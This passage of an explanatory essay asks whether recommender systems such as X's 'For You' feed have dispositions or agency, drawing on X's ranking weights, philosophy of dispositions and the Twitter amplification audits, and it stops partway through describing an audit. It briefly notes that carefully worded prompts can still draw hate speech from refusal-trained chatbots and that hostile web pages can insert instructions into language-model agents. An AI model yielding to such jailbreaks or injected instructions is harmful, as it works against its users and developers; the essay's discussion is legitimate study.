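# Whether machine learning systems on platforms can be treated as agents with dispositions

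## How recommender systems work, and three meanings of "agent"

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items (posts, videos, songs, products) for each user of a platform. Social networks, streaming services, online shops and news sites hold far more items than anyone could look through, so they use recommenders. Engineers train a model on records of what people clicked, watched and bought, rather than writing down in advance what each person will like. The trained system then chooses what people see next, which affects what they click, watch and buy. Similarly, companies train chatbots on human writing and on people's reactions to earlier answers, and the new answers influence the people who read them.

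Researchers disagree about how to describe such systems. Some sociologists and philosophers hold that a trained recommender has dispositions, meaning roughly that it would respond in characteristic ways under certain conditions, and that this makes it an agent of a limited kind. Others reply that only the people and companies behind the system act, or that agency belongs to the whole arrangement rather than to any single part. They disagree partly about how the systems behave and partly because computer scientists, sociologists and philosophers use the word "agent" for different things.

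### One visit to a feed

The social network X, formerly Twitter, is a convenient example because it has published much of its ranking code. The documentation for a May 2026 release describes the steps that produce its "For You" feed (X, 2026), and on 13 August the company added the numerical settings of its working system. Kumari, in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*, cites TechCrunch's estimate that the August code is 10 to 15 times larger than the previous release.

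Suppose a user, Marta, opens the app. X cannot run a computationally demanding model over every post each time someone opens the app, so software that needs less computation first draws up a shortlist. One component supplies recent posts from accounts Marta follows. Another searches the rest of the network. It turns her record of likes, replies and shares into a list of numbers, turns every post into a list of the same length, multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. Posts with the highest totals go on the shortlist. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), an account of the August code on the Russian news site SecurityLab, describes a cut from millions of posts to a small selection. Filters then remove duplicates, posts more than 48 hours old, posts Marta has already seen, and anything from accounts she has blocked.

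The next step is the ranking model, the trained part of the recommender that scores candidates. It uses Marta's history and each remaining post to estimate separate probabilities that she will like the post, reply to it, repost it, linger on it, report it, follow its author, or mute its author. X built the model so that a post gets the same probabilities whatever else is on the shortlist. Separate code then combines the probabilities into one score.

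People wrote the rules that then adjust the model's scores, and Antipov lists several. The code multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if Marta does not follow its author. It also lowers the score of each further post by the same author, though never below a quarter of its original value. Another component moves similar posts apart, and a boost for new authors can lift a new post from a small account to around fifteenth place. The system therefore still uses hand-set rules around the model, although X writes that it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". X's statement may fairly describe how the model judges relevance.

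The software sorts the posts, keeps the top ones, checks again for spam, violence and deleted posts, and displays the result. Marta likes one post, spends twenty seconds on another and scrolls past the rest, and the app logs what she did. The ranking model receives her updated history at her next visit and gives different probabilities because its input has changed, although its parameters (the numbers that training fixes) are the same. The parameters change when engineers later retrain the model on the logs of many users. A feed can therefore "adapt" to someone within minutes without any learning in the strict sense.

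Other large platforms work similarly. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used* (Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) names Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and TikTok as well as X, and describes a typical system as retrieving candidates, ranking them and then re-ranking them for secondary purposes such as diversity. The ranking stage usually computes a weighted sum, which can include predicted engagement, predicted answers to user surveys and the outputs of policy classifiers.

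### The scoring rule

In its simplest form the weighted sum is

$$\text{score} = \sum_k w_k \, p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the predicted chance that this user will take action $k$ (click, reply, share) and $w_k$ is a weight that the company sets. The trained model supplies the $p$'s. The $w$'s are settings in a configuration file.

The weights Antipov reports from the August code include 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply, 20 for sharing the post through a copied link, and −234 for a report. As an example, the weights for likes and replies can be applied to two posts, with invented predictions for Marta. One is a photo of a dog, which she may well like but is very unlikely to reply to. The other is a complaint about parking.

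| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score with reply weight 5 | Score with reply weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog photo | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Parking complaint | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.08 |

With X's weights, the dog photo scores 0.5 × 0.20 + 5 × 0.01 = 0.15 and the complaint scores 0.5 × 0.04 + 5 × 0.03 = 0.17, so the complaint comes first. If someone at the company lowers the reply weight to 2, the dog photo comes first. The two posts tie at a reply weight of 4. The trained model is the same in both columns. So if a feed favours quarrels, the tendency may lie in the model's predictions, in the company's weights, or in the two together, and Marta cannot tell which from looking at her screen.

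The weights multiply the predicted chances that a particular viewer will take each action, not counts of what other people have done. Antipov explains that the average predicted chance of a report is more than a thousand times lower than that of a like, so a report needs a huge negative weight to have any influence on the score. In the example, a 0.0002 chance that Marta will report the parking complaint lowers its score by about 0.047 to 0.123, below the dog's. People began to claim that one report cancels 468 likes, because 234 divided by 0.5 is 468, and on 14 August X's developers added a comment to the code to correct them. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post on the same code, gives matching ratios and rejects the 468 figure on the same grounds.

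The weights change over time. When Twitter first published ranking code in 2023, a like was worth half a retweet and a reply was worth 27 retweets, according to *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, a commentary from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics (CSMaP). A reply therefore counted 54 times as much as a like, compared with 10 times in August 2026. The comparison is loose, because the weights also compensate for how often each action occurs and X replaced the model between those dates. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us* notes that platforms often adjust such weights and that Twitter had already updated the published file once.

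A company can also change the predictions. In October 2026 Elon Musk, X's owner, announced a ranking model that better predicts how long people will view a post, and a retrieval model that looks for posts that people read to the end. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* presents this as a move away from likes, reposts and replies. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* is rightly more careful, because X hasn't disclosed how far the rollout has gone or how much the new predictions count relative to the old ones.

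### Supervised learning, reinforcement learning and the feedback loop

Supervised learning means training a model to match known outcomes. Each training example pairs a situation (this user, this history, this post) with what happened next, such as the user not replying. The model produces a probability of a reply, and the training procedure compares it with the outcome and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. This repeats over a vast number of examples. If the training goes well, about three in a hundred of the posts to which the model gives a 3 per cent chance of a reply will get one. The procedure rewards the model only for forecasting replies, not for causing them.

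In reinforcement learning, the system produces an output and then receives a number called the reward, rather than a correct answer to match. Training makes outputs more likely if they tend to lead to higher reward, often summed over many steps. Suppose many people click a lurid headline and then close the app in irritation. A supervised model of clicks will rate the headline highly. A reinforcement learning system trained on total minutes of use over the following week could come to rate it low, because the reward also depends on what happens after the click. The system could equally come to favour whatever keeps people from leaving.

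Lazar and colleagues describe today's attention-allocating systems as based on deep reinforcement learning. But X's documentation describes a model that outputs the probabilities of recorded actions, as a supervised model does, with fixed weights applied afterwards. The difference matters for whether a recommender pursues goals, because only reinforcement learning trains a system directly on the consequences of its own outputs.

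With both methods, the system's outputs shape what users do, and what users do becomes new training data. This feedback loop can preserve an error indefinitely. Suppose that Marta would like 7 per cent of gardening posts and 6 per cent of cooking posts, but the model's estimates are 5 and 6 per cent. The feed therefore shows her only cooking posts. Her responses confirm the cooking estimate, but the log contains nothing that could correct the gardening estimate. The model can be accurate about everything Marta sees and still be wrong about what she would prefer. Bandit algorithms, a simple kind of reinforcement learning, partly remedy this by sometimes showing users an item of uncertain appeal to learn whether they like it.

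Marta may change too. After a year of cooking posts, she may want more of them than she did at the start, which is called a preference shift. Her logged behaviour would then match a forecast that the feed had helped to make true. Lazar and colleagues describe another loop across the whole platform, in which more users produce more behavioural data, the data improve the recommendations, and better recommendations attract more users.

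Companies decide which responses enter the feedback loop. Antipov reports that X counts a negative reaction in ranking only if the person saw the post through the home feed. A group that shares a link to a post in a chat and reports the post in unison should therefore have much less effect than expected from its size.

### Where language models come in

Language models are used in ranking in more than one way, and the name "Grok", which belongs to the chatbot of Musk's AI company xAI, can make these ways hard to tell apart. X's ranking model uses a transformer, the type of neural network on which chatbots run, adapted from the published code of Grok-1. A chatbot's transformer receives a sequence of words and outputs probabilities for the next word. X's ranking model receives a sequence of a person's past engagements plus a candidate post, and outputs probabilities for likes, replies and other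 engagements, without first reasoning in words about whether the person would enjoy the post.

Language models also label content. Lazar and colleagues call a system "LM-assisted" when a language model classifies items or scores how well they match a user inside an otherwise conventional pipeline. X uses Grok to predict whether a post might break its rules, and Kumari reports that the company left these systems out of the August release so that spammers could not study them. Before that release, *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, expressed doubt that partial code would bring clarity, partly because Grok's role in setting priorities was uncertain. The August release removes some of that doubt because it includes the code that trains and serves the ranking model, but the doubt remains for the withheld systems.

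In a more radical design, which Lazar and colleagues call an "LM-agent" recommender, the language model determines when to search for new items, call other software and revise its profile of the user. A person could tell it in plain words what she wants to keep up with, and it would gather material from across the open web without needing a platform's behavioural data. They offer this as a proposal, not a description of how the big platforms work, and its open problems include computing cost and hostile web pages that insert their own instructions.

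### Three meanings of "agent"

The word "agent" in "LM-agent" comes from computing, where it means a program that selects actions towards a goal. Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman (2018), in *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users*, give a more exact version for systems that learn. Their agent is any program that one can describe as having a model of its environment, using the model to take actions that achieve its goals, and gathering information with which to update the model. In the idealised case it works out the expected utility of each available action $a$ in the current state $s_i$:

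$$EU(a, s_i) = \sum_j P(s_j \mid a, s_i)\, U(a, s_j)$$

$P$ is the probability that the action will lead to state $s_j$, $U$ is the value of that outcome, and the agent takes the action with the highest total. The feed's scoring rule has the same form. Showing Marta the parking complaint is the action, her possible responses are the outcomes, the ranking model supplies the probabilities, and the company's weights are the utilities. Burr and colleagues draw the same parallel with Google's advertising system, which combines the chance that a user will click an advertisement with the price of the click.

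This sense of "agent" doesn't specify what the agent is made of, so it covers animals, firms and software. A program can qualify without any awareness of what it is doing. The designer normally picks the utility function and keeps it fixed.

In sociology, an agent is whoever makes a difference to events. Sociologists usually contrast agents with structure, the lasting social arrangements that limit and enable what individuals do. For example, a leader without whom a strike would not have happened is an agent in it, but a bystander is not. Sociologists disagree over whether anything other than people and their organisations can be an agent.

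Philosophers commonly use "agent" to mean a being that acts for reasons. A man who throws a vase because he is angry with its owner acts in this sense, since he saw a reason to throw it and threw it for that reason. If he had tripped and knocked it over, he would only have caused it to break. On this view, a full explanation of an action mentions what the agent believed and wanted, and something that merely causes an outcome, however important, is not an agent.

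The same feed can be an agent in one of these senses and not in another. When X's software puts the parking complaint above the dog photo, it selects an ordering by its expected score, so it is an agent in the computing sense. If Marta then joins the quarrel and the quarrel spreads, the ordering has also affected events, and a sociologist who admits non-human agents can count the feed as one. On the usual philosophical account it is still not an agent, because the software doesn't treat the reply weight of 5 as a reason for anything, although the engineer who chose the number presumably had reasons. The August release includes synthetic data and a scaled-down configuration, so anyone can run the recommender on their own machine. There, the software still selects orderings towards a goal, but no user sees them, so it is an agent only in the computing sense. A feed that lists the newest posts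 first doesn't predict or weigh anything, but it can still change what a crowd argues about, so it can be an agent in the sociological sense without being one in the computing sense.

Burr and colleagues claim only that such programs represent their surroundings and choose according to their preferences, which is enough for agency in the computing sense. They take no position on whether the programs are moral agents.

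## What a disposition is, and whether a trained model can have one

A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, because it would break if something struck it hard enough. Fragility is a disposition, a property that a thing has because of what it would do under certain conditions, whether or not those conditions arise. People who say that Marta's feed favours quarrels usually mean something of this kind. They expect the feed that showed her a quarrel this morning to put other quarrels near the top on other days.

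In *Intelligent capacities in artificial systems*, the philosophers Kasirzadeh and McGeer distinguish the strength of a disposition from its robustness. Strength is how likely the behaviour is when the conditions hold, and robustness is how wide the range of conditions is. A dog that nearly always sits at its owner's command but ignores everyone else has a strong disposition to sit on command, but not a robust one. Neither depends on how often the dog sits, since its owner may rarely give the command.

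The simplest way to define a disposition is the simple conditional analysis:

*x is disposed to do M in conditions C if and only if x would do M if C held.*

For the glass, M is breaking and C is being struck. Ryle, Goodman and Quine all endorsed this analysis, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006). The entry also distinguishes words like "fragile", which leave the conditions unstated, from full descriptions like "disposed to break when struck". Complaints about feeds usually omit the conditions too. To check whether a feed "favours quarrels", someone must first restate the phrase as something like "disposed to place a post from a quarrel above an otherwise similar post, when both are on the shortlist of a user who has replied to quarrels before".

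On the simple analysis, a recommender obviously has dispositions. With the reply weight at 5, X's software would put the parking complaint above the dog photo if both were on Marta's shortlist. But most philosophers now think the simple analysis is wrong, and the kinds of cases that count against it can also make a test of a platform give the wrong result.

### Finks, masks and mimics

C. B. Martin published the best-known counterexample in 1994, and David Lewis describes it in *Finkish Dispositions* (1997). A live wire is disposed to conduct electricity when a conductor touches it. Martin imagines a device, the "electro-fink", that makes the wire go dead the instant a conductor touches it. The wire is live while untouched, but it would not conduct if a conductor touched it. Philosophers call such a disposition finkish, because testing for it would remove it. The device can also work in reverse,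 making a dead wire live at a touch. It is then true that the wire would conduct if a conductor touched it, although the untouched wire lacks the disposition.

Some philosophers doubted that a disposition could vanish quickly enough. If the wire stays live for even a moment after the touch, it will conduct for that moment. Lewis replied by choosing an effect that takes time, a current that lasts long enough and is strong enough to electrocute someone. A fast circuit-breaker could prevent that without any magic.

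An online learner, which updates its parameters after each interaction, can be finkish in the same way. Suppose such a learner has shown 100 cooking posts and 100 gardening posts, has had 6 clicks on cooking and 5 on gardening, and always shows whichever kind has the higher click rate so far. If users' clicks kept the two rates where they are, it would show cooking posts indefinitely. An auditor then opens a test account and records a thousand recommendations without clicking on any. The twenty-first ignored cooking post brings the cooking rate to 6 in 121, just under gardening's 5 in 100, so the learner switches to gardening. The gardening rate then falls as well, and the learner alternates between the two kinds for the rest of the test. The auditor counts about 555 cooking posts and 445 gardening posts and reports only a slight lean toward cooking, because the test itself removed most of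 the tendency.

X's ranking model doesn't behave like this, because a click doesn't change its parameters. If a test account likes ten quarrels and then receives more of them, the auditor has learned how the model was already disposed to respond to that kind of history.

Whether a learner's own updating rule can count as a fink is disputed. In Lewis's clearest case, the interference comes from outside, from a sorcerer who will cast a protective spell on a fragile glass the moment anything strikes it. Lewis concludes that the glass is as fragile as others from the same production line because it is an exact duplicate of them. An updating rule, by contrast, is part of the learner. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Choi holds that a thing with a built-in safeguard of this sort lacks the disposition altogether. Lewis would say it has two opposite dispositions. In *Dispositions,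 Rules, and Finks*, Handfield and Bird raise a related difficulty about people who follow rules imperfectly. One can't explain away these people's lapses as interference if the interfering dispositions are lasting and internal to them. An auditor can largely avoid the dispute by stating whether the test is of the model as it stands or of the service that people use. The updating should be off for a test of the model and on for a test of the service, with test accounts that click as people do.

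Johnston and Bird gave a different counterexample, in which someone wraps a fragile glass in packing material. The glass keeps its structure but no longer breaks when struck. Johnston says the packing masks the disposition, and Bird calls it an antidote. According to *Antidotes all the way down?* (Bird 2004), finks and antidotes show that a thing can have a disposition while the matching conditional is false.

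A filter applied after ranking does the same job as the packing. X checks for violence after the ranking model has scored the posts. If the model gave violent clips high scores and the filter caught every one, no user would see them until someone switched the filter off. Choi and Gundersen would instead describe the wrapped glass as disposed only to break when struck *without packing*, and Lewis suspects that the choice between the two descriptions is mere book-keeping. Either description works for a platform if it is clear whether the claim is about the model, which the filter surrounds like packing, or the feed, which includes the filter.

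In the remaining kind of case, a mimic, the expected result occurs without the disposition. In Lewis's example, the Hater of Styrofoam hears the distinctive sound of a struck styrofoam dish, comes over and tears the dish apart. The dish would end up broken if struck, but it is not fragile in the way that glass is. A sudden news event can mislead an observer of a feed in the same way. After an earthquake, Marta's feed fills with distressing posts, as it would if it simply listed the newest posts. An observer who compared it with the week before might conclude that the ranking model promotes distress.

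Lewis deals with this case by making the process part of what "fragile" means, so that a fragile thing must break by a direct and standard route. But he adds that some dispositional words don't require this. HIV is a lethal virus even though it kills indirectly, by weakening the body's defences against other infections. "Promotes outrage" could work like "fragile" or like "lethal". Suppose a feed puts calm posts first, and its users reliably start quarrels underneath them. The feed may be disposed to produce outrage even though it doesn't rank outrage highly. Critics and defenders of a platform could both be right about whether it promotes outrage if one side counts indirect routes and the other doesn't.

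### The basis in a ranking model

Lewis's repair relies on a disposition's basis, the underlying state that makes the disposition hold, such as the molecular structure of glass. On his revised analysis, a thing is disposed to give a response to a stimulus if it has an intrinsic property that would join with the stimulus to cause the response, provided the stimulus came and the thing kept the property for long enough. The property and the stimulus must also be the complete cause as far as the thing's own properties go. The wire attached to the electro-fink now counts as live because it would conduct if it kept the property that the device would remove.

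In a ranking model, the basis is its parameters and the fixed arrangement of calculations that uses them. The parameters can stay exactly the same while the model computes a score, so someone with access can actually carry out Lewis's supposition by copying the model, switching off any updating and feeding in the stimulus. Nobody can do quite this with glass because, as Lewis points out, a struck glass that kept its *entire* inner character would not even vibrate, so it would not break.

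Lewis uses the example of Willie to explain why the basis of a disposition must be intrinsic. Willie is a weakling and a pacifist, but his very big brother is neither, so anyone who bothers Willie gets hurt. Lewis assigns the dangerous disposition to the brother because its basis is in him. X's ranking model is like Willie in the case of the parking complaint, because the company's reply weight lies outside the model. The model on its own is disposed to give the complaint a 3 per cent chance of a reply. Only the model and the settings together are disposed to place the complaint above the dog.

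Masks and mimics remain a problem for Lewis's analysis, and Busck Gundersen (2017) examined a range of defences and concluded that none succeeds. Manley and Wasserman, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, give up the single conditional. They propose that a thing is disposed to do M in C if it would do M in a suitable proportion of possible C-cases. This suits recommenders well because it tolerates exceptions and allows one feed to be *more* disposed than another to show quarrels. The main difficulty is how to weigh infinitely many possible cases against each other. A platform's logs help by supplying a finite set of real requests, but an auditor must still choose how to weight them. Counting every visit once gives heavy users more weight than counting every user once, and the two methods may give different results.

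Retraining a model replaces the basis of its disposition. Suppose X retrains its model and the new one also assigns posts from quarrels a higher chance of a reply than otherwise similar posts. Armstrong identifies a disposition with its basis, so for him the new model has a new disposition. Prior takes a disposition to be the property of having some suitable basis, so for her the new model can have the same disposition as the old one. Lewis leans towards Prior. He also describes a glass that, if struck, would lose its basis for fragility but gain a different one and still break, though the break would not display the fragility it had before the blow.

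Prior's view is more useful here because it lets us say that a feed kept a tendency through a hundred retrainings. Repeated tests are needed to establish whether it did, since a tendency may not carry over from the old parameters to the new ones. There is some reason to expect tendencies to persist when engineers keep the same training objective, because the feedback loop carries the old model's choices into the new data. A tendency can also end without retraining, for example when someone edits the reply weight.

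### Single outputs, averages, purposes and biases

A single output is weak evidence of a disposition. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) notes that when an AI model fails one test item, the cause may be ambiguous wording, an accident of text generation or a fault in the software that reads the answer. The paper defines a capability as a consistent pattern over groups of similar test items. A single success can also mislead. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) excludes lucky guesses by setting a minimum probability of success below which a correct answer doesn't count as stable capability. A chatbot with a 1 per cent chance of solving a problem has about a 63 per cent chance of solving it at least once in a hundred independent attempts, so a screenshot of one success doesn't show that it can solve the problem reliably.

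The right minimum depends on what is at stake. Kasirzadeh and McGeer note that people may reasonably call a dog aggressive even if it rarely attacks. Similarly, a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice once in ten thousand conversations has a weak disposition that its users have good reason to care about.

An average over the posts in a feed is hard to interpret without knowing what was on the shortlists. Suppose that 40 per cent of the posts in Marta's feed last month came from quarrels. If 40 per cent of the posts on her shortlists did too, choosing at random would have produced the same figure, so the ranking did not change the share. If only 10 per cent did, the ranking probably raised the share a lot. An average over the training data is even less informative about the model, because two models trained on the same log can respond quite differently to a post that was not in it.

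A system's purpose is also distinct from its dispositions. The purpose of an umbrella is to keep off the rain, even if it leaks. Musk stated a purpose for X's new viewing-time model when he announced it, but only measurement can show what the model is disposed to do. Systems also have dispositions that nobody intended, including most of the ones that worry critics.

"Bias" can mean a consistent error, an unfair difference in treatment, or a lean in some direction. Only a lean is just a disposition, because the other two also involve a standard that the system fails to meet. X's 0.75 multiplier disposes the feed to place posts lower if they come from accounts the user doesn't follow, but whether this is unfair depends on whether those posts ought to get equal treatment. A model can also be statistically biased without affecting the feed. If it doubled every probability, all its forecasts would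 be wrong, but the order of the posts would not change.

### Swapping one attribute

The most direct way to look for a disposition in a recommender is to change one attribute of an item, hold everything else fixed, and measure the change in the probability that the system shows it. For an attribute with values $a$ and $a'$, tested on $n$ requests, the average effect is

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[P(\text{shown}\mid a', z_i) - P(\text{shown}\mid a, z_i)\Big]$$

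where $z_i$ stands for everything else about request $i$, including the user, her history, the competing posts and the company's settings.

X's rule about authors is an example. The parking complaint scored 0.17 when Marta followed its author. If she didn't follow the author and the model's predictions stayed the same, the score would fall to about 0.13, below the dog photo's 0.15. If only one post fits on her screen, the complaint's chance of being shown would drop from 1 to 0. If the competing post had scored 0.10, the same change would have made no difference. Because the effect depends on the competing posts, the formula averages over many requests. If the change pushed a post off the screen in 120 requests out of 1,000 and never brought one on, $\Delta$ would be −0.12.

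The test also deals with the three troublesome cases. The test can't alter the parameters while updating is switched off, so there is no fink. The tester can detect a mask by comparing the model's scores before the filter with what users see after it. A news event affects both versions of the post equally, because both are ranked against the same shortlist on the same day.

Holding everything else fixed is easy for an attribute that the software stores as a separate entry, such as whether Marta follows the author, but much harder for anger. Someone who rewrites an angry post as a calm one will probably also change its length and perhaps its subject, and the measured effect will mix all three. A post may also never reach the ranking model, so testing that model alone would miss a tendency in the software that draws up the shortlist. Outsiders can rarely run the test in this form, so audits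 have to approximate it.

### When a model has a capability

A capability is a disposition with a standard of success. Being able to add means getting sums right, whereas a feed's tendency to favour quarrels has no such standard. Philosophers have proposed a "conditional analysis of model abilities", which adapts the old idea that a person can do something if she would do it if she tried. A model has no obvious equivalent of trying, so they substitute a condition about how best to explain its output. On their account, a model can do a task if, under some set of background conditions, such as a way of wording the prompt, its output reliably succeeds across examples of the task when that output is best explained by its being directed at the task.

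The explanatory condition excludes coincidences. Suppose a user tells a chatbot to answer 57 whatever comes next, and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The answer is correct, but it is no evidence that the chatbot can add, because it would still be 57 if the user changed 23 to 24. For an output to count as directed at addition, it should change when the numbers change and stay the same when only the phrasing changes. This test is close to the attribute swap, except that some swaps must have an effect and others must have none.

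The same check is useful for recommenders, although its proponents developed it for language models. Suppose X's ranking model forecasts Marta's replies accurately. It might have learned something about her, or everyone might reply to the same few posts. If replacing her history with a stranger's barely changes the forecasts, the model is relying on the posts' popularity.

The analysis also separates what a model can do from what it usually does. Companies use people's ratings of chatbots' answers to train the chatbots to refuse harmful requests. A chatbot trained this way may write hate speech far less often, but carefully worded prompts can still draw it out. On this account, the training mostly changed how often the chatbot "tries" and left the ability in place. The analysis has trouble with training so thorough that no prompt could ever produce hate speech. It might still be true that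 the chatbot would succeed if it tried, though most people would say it had lost the ability. The same problem arises for people who could do something if they tried but can't try. One possible fix is to require that the model have some available action by which it would do the thing.

None of this assumes that the model is an agent. The proponents deliberately leave that question open, and scientists already use the same language when they say that an enzyme is able to digest certain proteins.

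### Object-centred dispositions and agent-based abilities

In their chapter of *Artificial Dispositions*, edited by William A. Bauer and Anna Marmodoro, Kasirzadeh and McGeer argue that some learned dispositions do involve agency. They start from Ryle, who thought that human intelligence consists of dispositions but denied that these are all of the same kind as fragility. Fragility, solubility and conductivity are *object-centred* dispositions, while tying shoelaces, playing chess and speaking a language are *agent-based* abilities.

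In distinguishing agents from objects, Kasirzadeh and McGeer emphasise how abilities arise, and put little weight on the idea that agents act while objects only undergo things. A person acquires an ability, such as speaking French, by attempting it, getting feedback and adjusting. She also has to keep practising or the ability gets rusty, whereas glass needs no practice to be fragile. Kasirzadeh and McGeer follow Ryle in dividing abilities into habits, which repeat a fixed routine, and skills, which a person keeps adapting to new circumstances.

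They then compare two kinds of AI. A classical chess program follows rules that a programmer wrote. If an opponent beats it a hundred times with the same trick, the trick will work again, because losing doesn't change the program. Its ability to play is therefore object-centred, like the fragility of glass. A reinforcement learning system starts with more or less random moves and improves by trial and error. Because it acquired its ability through practice, they conclude that the ability is agent-based. Simple systems of this kind have something like habits, and more advanced ones, among which they include some recommenders, have something closer to skills.

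They accept that the match with human abilities is imperfect and call the result a "blended" ability. Unlike people, a trained system keeps its performance without practice, and engineers can copy the whole ability to another machine at once. The system may also fail without warning when conditions differ slightly from those in training.

These concessions weaken the argument more than Kasirzadeh and McGeer allow. They distinguished abilities from fragility on the grounds that abilities are acquired by practice and decay without it, but a trained system's abilities don't decay without practice. The first criterion is also doubtful, because a copy of a trained system has never practised, yet it has the same parameters and would behave in the same way. Kasirzadeh and McGeer accept that a physical duplicate of a skilled creature would have the same abilities, but they set the case aside because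 biological abilities need upkeep. Software duplicates are routine and need no upkeep. Once engineers stop the learning, a reinforcement learning system will lose to the same trick as often as the classical program does.

Kasirzadeh and McGeer describe practice as *intentionally* producing an approximation of the ability and then reshaping one's behaviour. If practice requires intention, they need to show that trial and error in a reinforcement learning system is intentional, and the rewards alone don't show this. If practice doesn't require intention, the system is an agent in roughly the computing sense, which nobody disputes.

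X's ranking model fits neither of Kasirzadeh and McGeer's categories well. Unlike the classical chess program, it learns from data, but the learning is supervised and engineers decide when to retrain it. Kasirzadeh and McGeer mention that people can change the dispositions of glass by tempering it, and they don't regard this as the glass practising. Retraining a ranking model looks more like tempering glass than like a pianist practising scales. Their argument is stronger for a recommender that keeps trying out items and adjusting to the response, since at least its behaviour drives its own development.

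A trained model can have dispositions in the same plain sense as a glass, but this settles very little about whether it is an agent, because dispositions are so easy to have. A feed that lists the newest posts first is disposed to put a new post at the top. By Lewis's analysis, even an ordinary glass is disposed to astonish any sufficiently knowledgeable observer who sees it struck without any change inside the glass. If a ranking model is an agent, this must be because of the kind of dispositions it has, or because of something else about it.

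## Whether recommenders show stable tendencies: audits and experiments

Outsiders who can't run an attribute swap on a platform's ranking model can still observe how the system responds to different users and settings. In *Machine behaviour* (2019), Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues proposed a science of such observations, modelled partly on ethology, the study of animal behaviour. An ethologist can establish when a gull attacks its neighbours without understanding its brain. Rahwan and colleagues note that companies keep much of their code and training data secret, so outsiders can often see only a system's inputs and outputs. Even with the code, people may not be able to predict what a system will do, especially if its output changes its surroundings.

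They take four questions about any behaviour from Nikolaas Tinbergen, one of ethology's founders: what function it serves, what mechanism produces it, how it develops in the individual, and how it evolved. When the parking complaint tops Marta's feed, the mechanism is the predicted reply and the reply weight, and the development is the training that led the model to predict a reply. The function might be to keep people on X, and the evolutionary history would include the Grok-1 code that X adapted. But there is a tendency to explain only if the feed regularly puts quarrels first. Researchers use audits to infer such tendencies from outside the system, by controlling its inputs or comparing its outputs.

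The programme doesn't assume that algorithms have agency in any demanding sense. Rahwan and colleagues apply the term "AI agents" liberally to both simple and complex decision-making algorithms, and SF Magazine's *Understanding Machine Behavior* quotes Rahwan on "machines with agency". But the field's founders explain in Nautilus' *Machine Behavior Needs to Be an Academic Discipline* that studying algorithms this way doesn't make them socially responsible for what they do. Similarly, a dog's owner is responsible if the dog bites a bystander, but it is still useful to predict the dog's behaviour.

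The simplest way to measure a recommender's influence is to count clicks on its recommendations. By this measure, recommenders account for roughly 10 to 30 per cent of a site's activity. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) considers this figure too high, perhaps by a lot. Someone who visits Amazon for winter gloves may click on a recommended hat, but she might have searched for a hat anyway. An audit therefore needs evidence of what would have happened under other conditions. A platform can get this evidence by withholding the ranking from randomly chosen users. Outsiders can use automated accounts whose behaviour they control, or collect real users' feeds and compare them with a different ordering.

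### Withholding the ranking at Twitter

When Twitter began to rank its home feed by machine learning in 2016, it left a random 1 per cent of its users on the old feed, which listed the newest posts first. Huszár, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, compared this group, which included nearly two million daily active accounts, with a sample of users who had the ranked feed. Several of them worked for Twitter. For any set of tweets, they calculated

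$$\text{amplification} = \left(\frac{\text{share of ranked-feed users who saw one}}{\text{share of newest-first users who saw one}} - 1\right)\times 100\%$$

so 0 per cent means that ranking made no difference to the tweets' reach and 100 per cent means that it doubled it.

They applied this to tweets that legislators in seven countries posted from 3,634 accounts between April and August 2020. In six countries, the ranking amplified the largest mainstream party of the right more than its counterpart on the left. The gap was widest in Canada (167 per cent for the Conservatives and 43 per cent for the Liberals) and the United Kingdom (176 per cent for the Conservatives and 112 per cent for Labour). In Germany there was no significant difference. The ranking generally amplified far-left and far-right parties less than moderate parties in the same country.

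When Huszár and colleagues compared the amplification of individual politicians, they detected no difference between parties. This is compatible with the party-level result because politicians' audiences overlap. Suppose that two parties each have two politicians, and that ranking doubles every politician's reach from 100 users to 200. If the first party's politicians always reach different people, the party's reach rises from 200 to 400, or by 100 per cent. If the second party's politicians reach different people on the newest-first feed but share 100 viewers on the ranked feed, the party's reach rises from 200 to 300, or by 50 per cent. There is therefore good evidence that Twitter's ranking favoured the right in terms of parties' combined audiences, but this doesn't show how the ranking handled any one politician's tweets.

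This design is very good for detecting a tendency of the whole feed, because it uses real users, real requests and random assignment. It is much worse for identifying what produces the tendency. The ranked feed differed from the newest-first feed in its shortlist, model and settings, and it included posts from accounts that people didn't follow. Huszár and colleagues suggest that parties may use Twitter differently, in which case the ranking may have responded to a style of posting rather than to politics.

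The randomised comparison also had two weaknesses. Users of the newest-first feed still saw what users of the ranked feed chose to share, which probably made the measured differences smaller than the real effects. Twitter also used the differences between the groups to improve its ranking, so the system changed during the experiment, partly because of the results.

### Two orderings of one person's feed

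*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports an audit of Twitter's ranking done without the company's help. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users, who installed a browser extension. The extension saved the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, while an overlay kept the person from reading them early. At the same moment, the researchers collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets, shown in random order.

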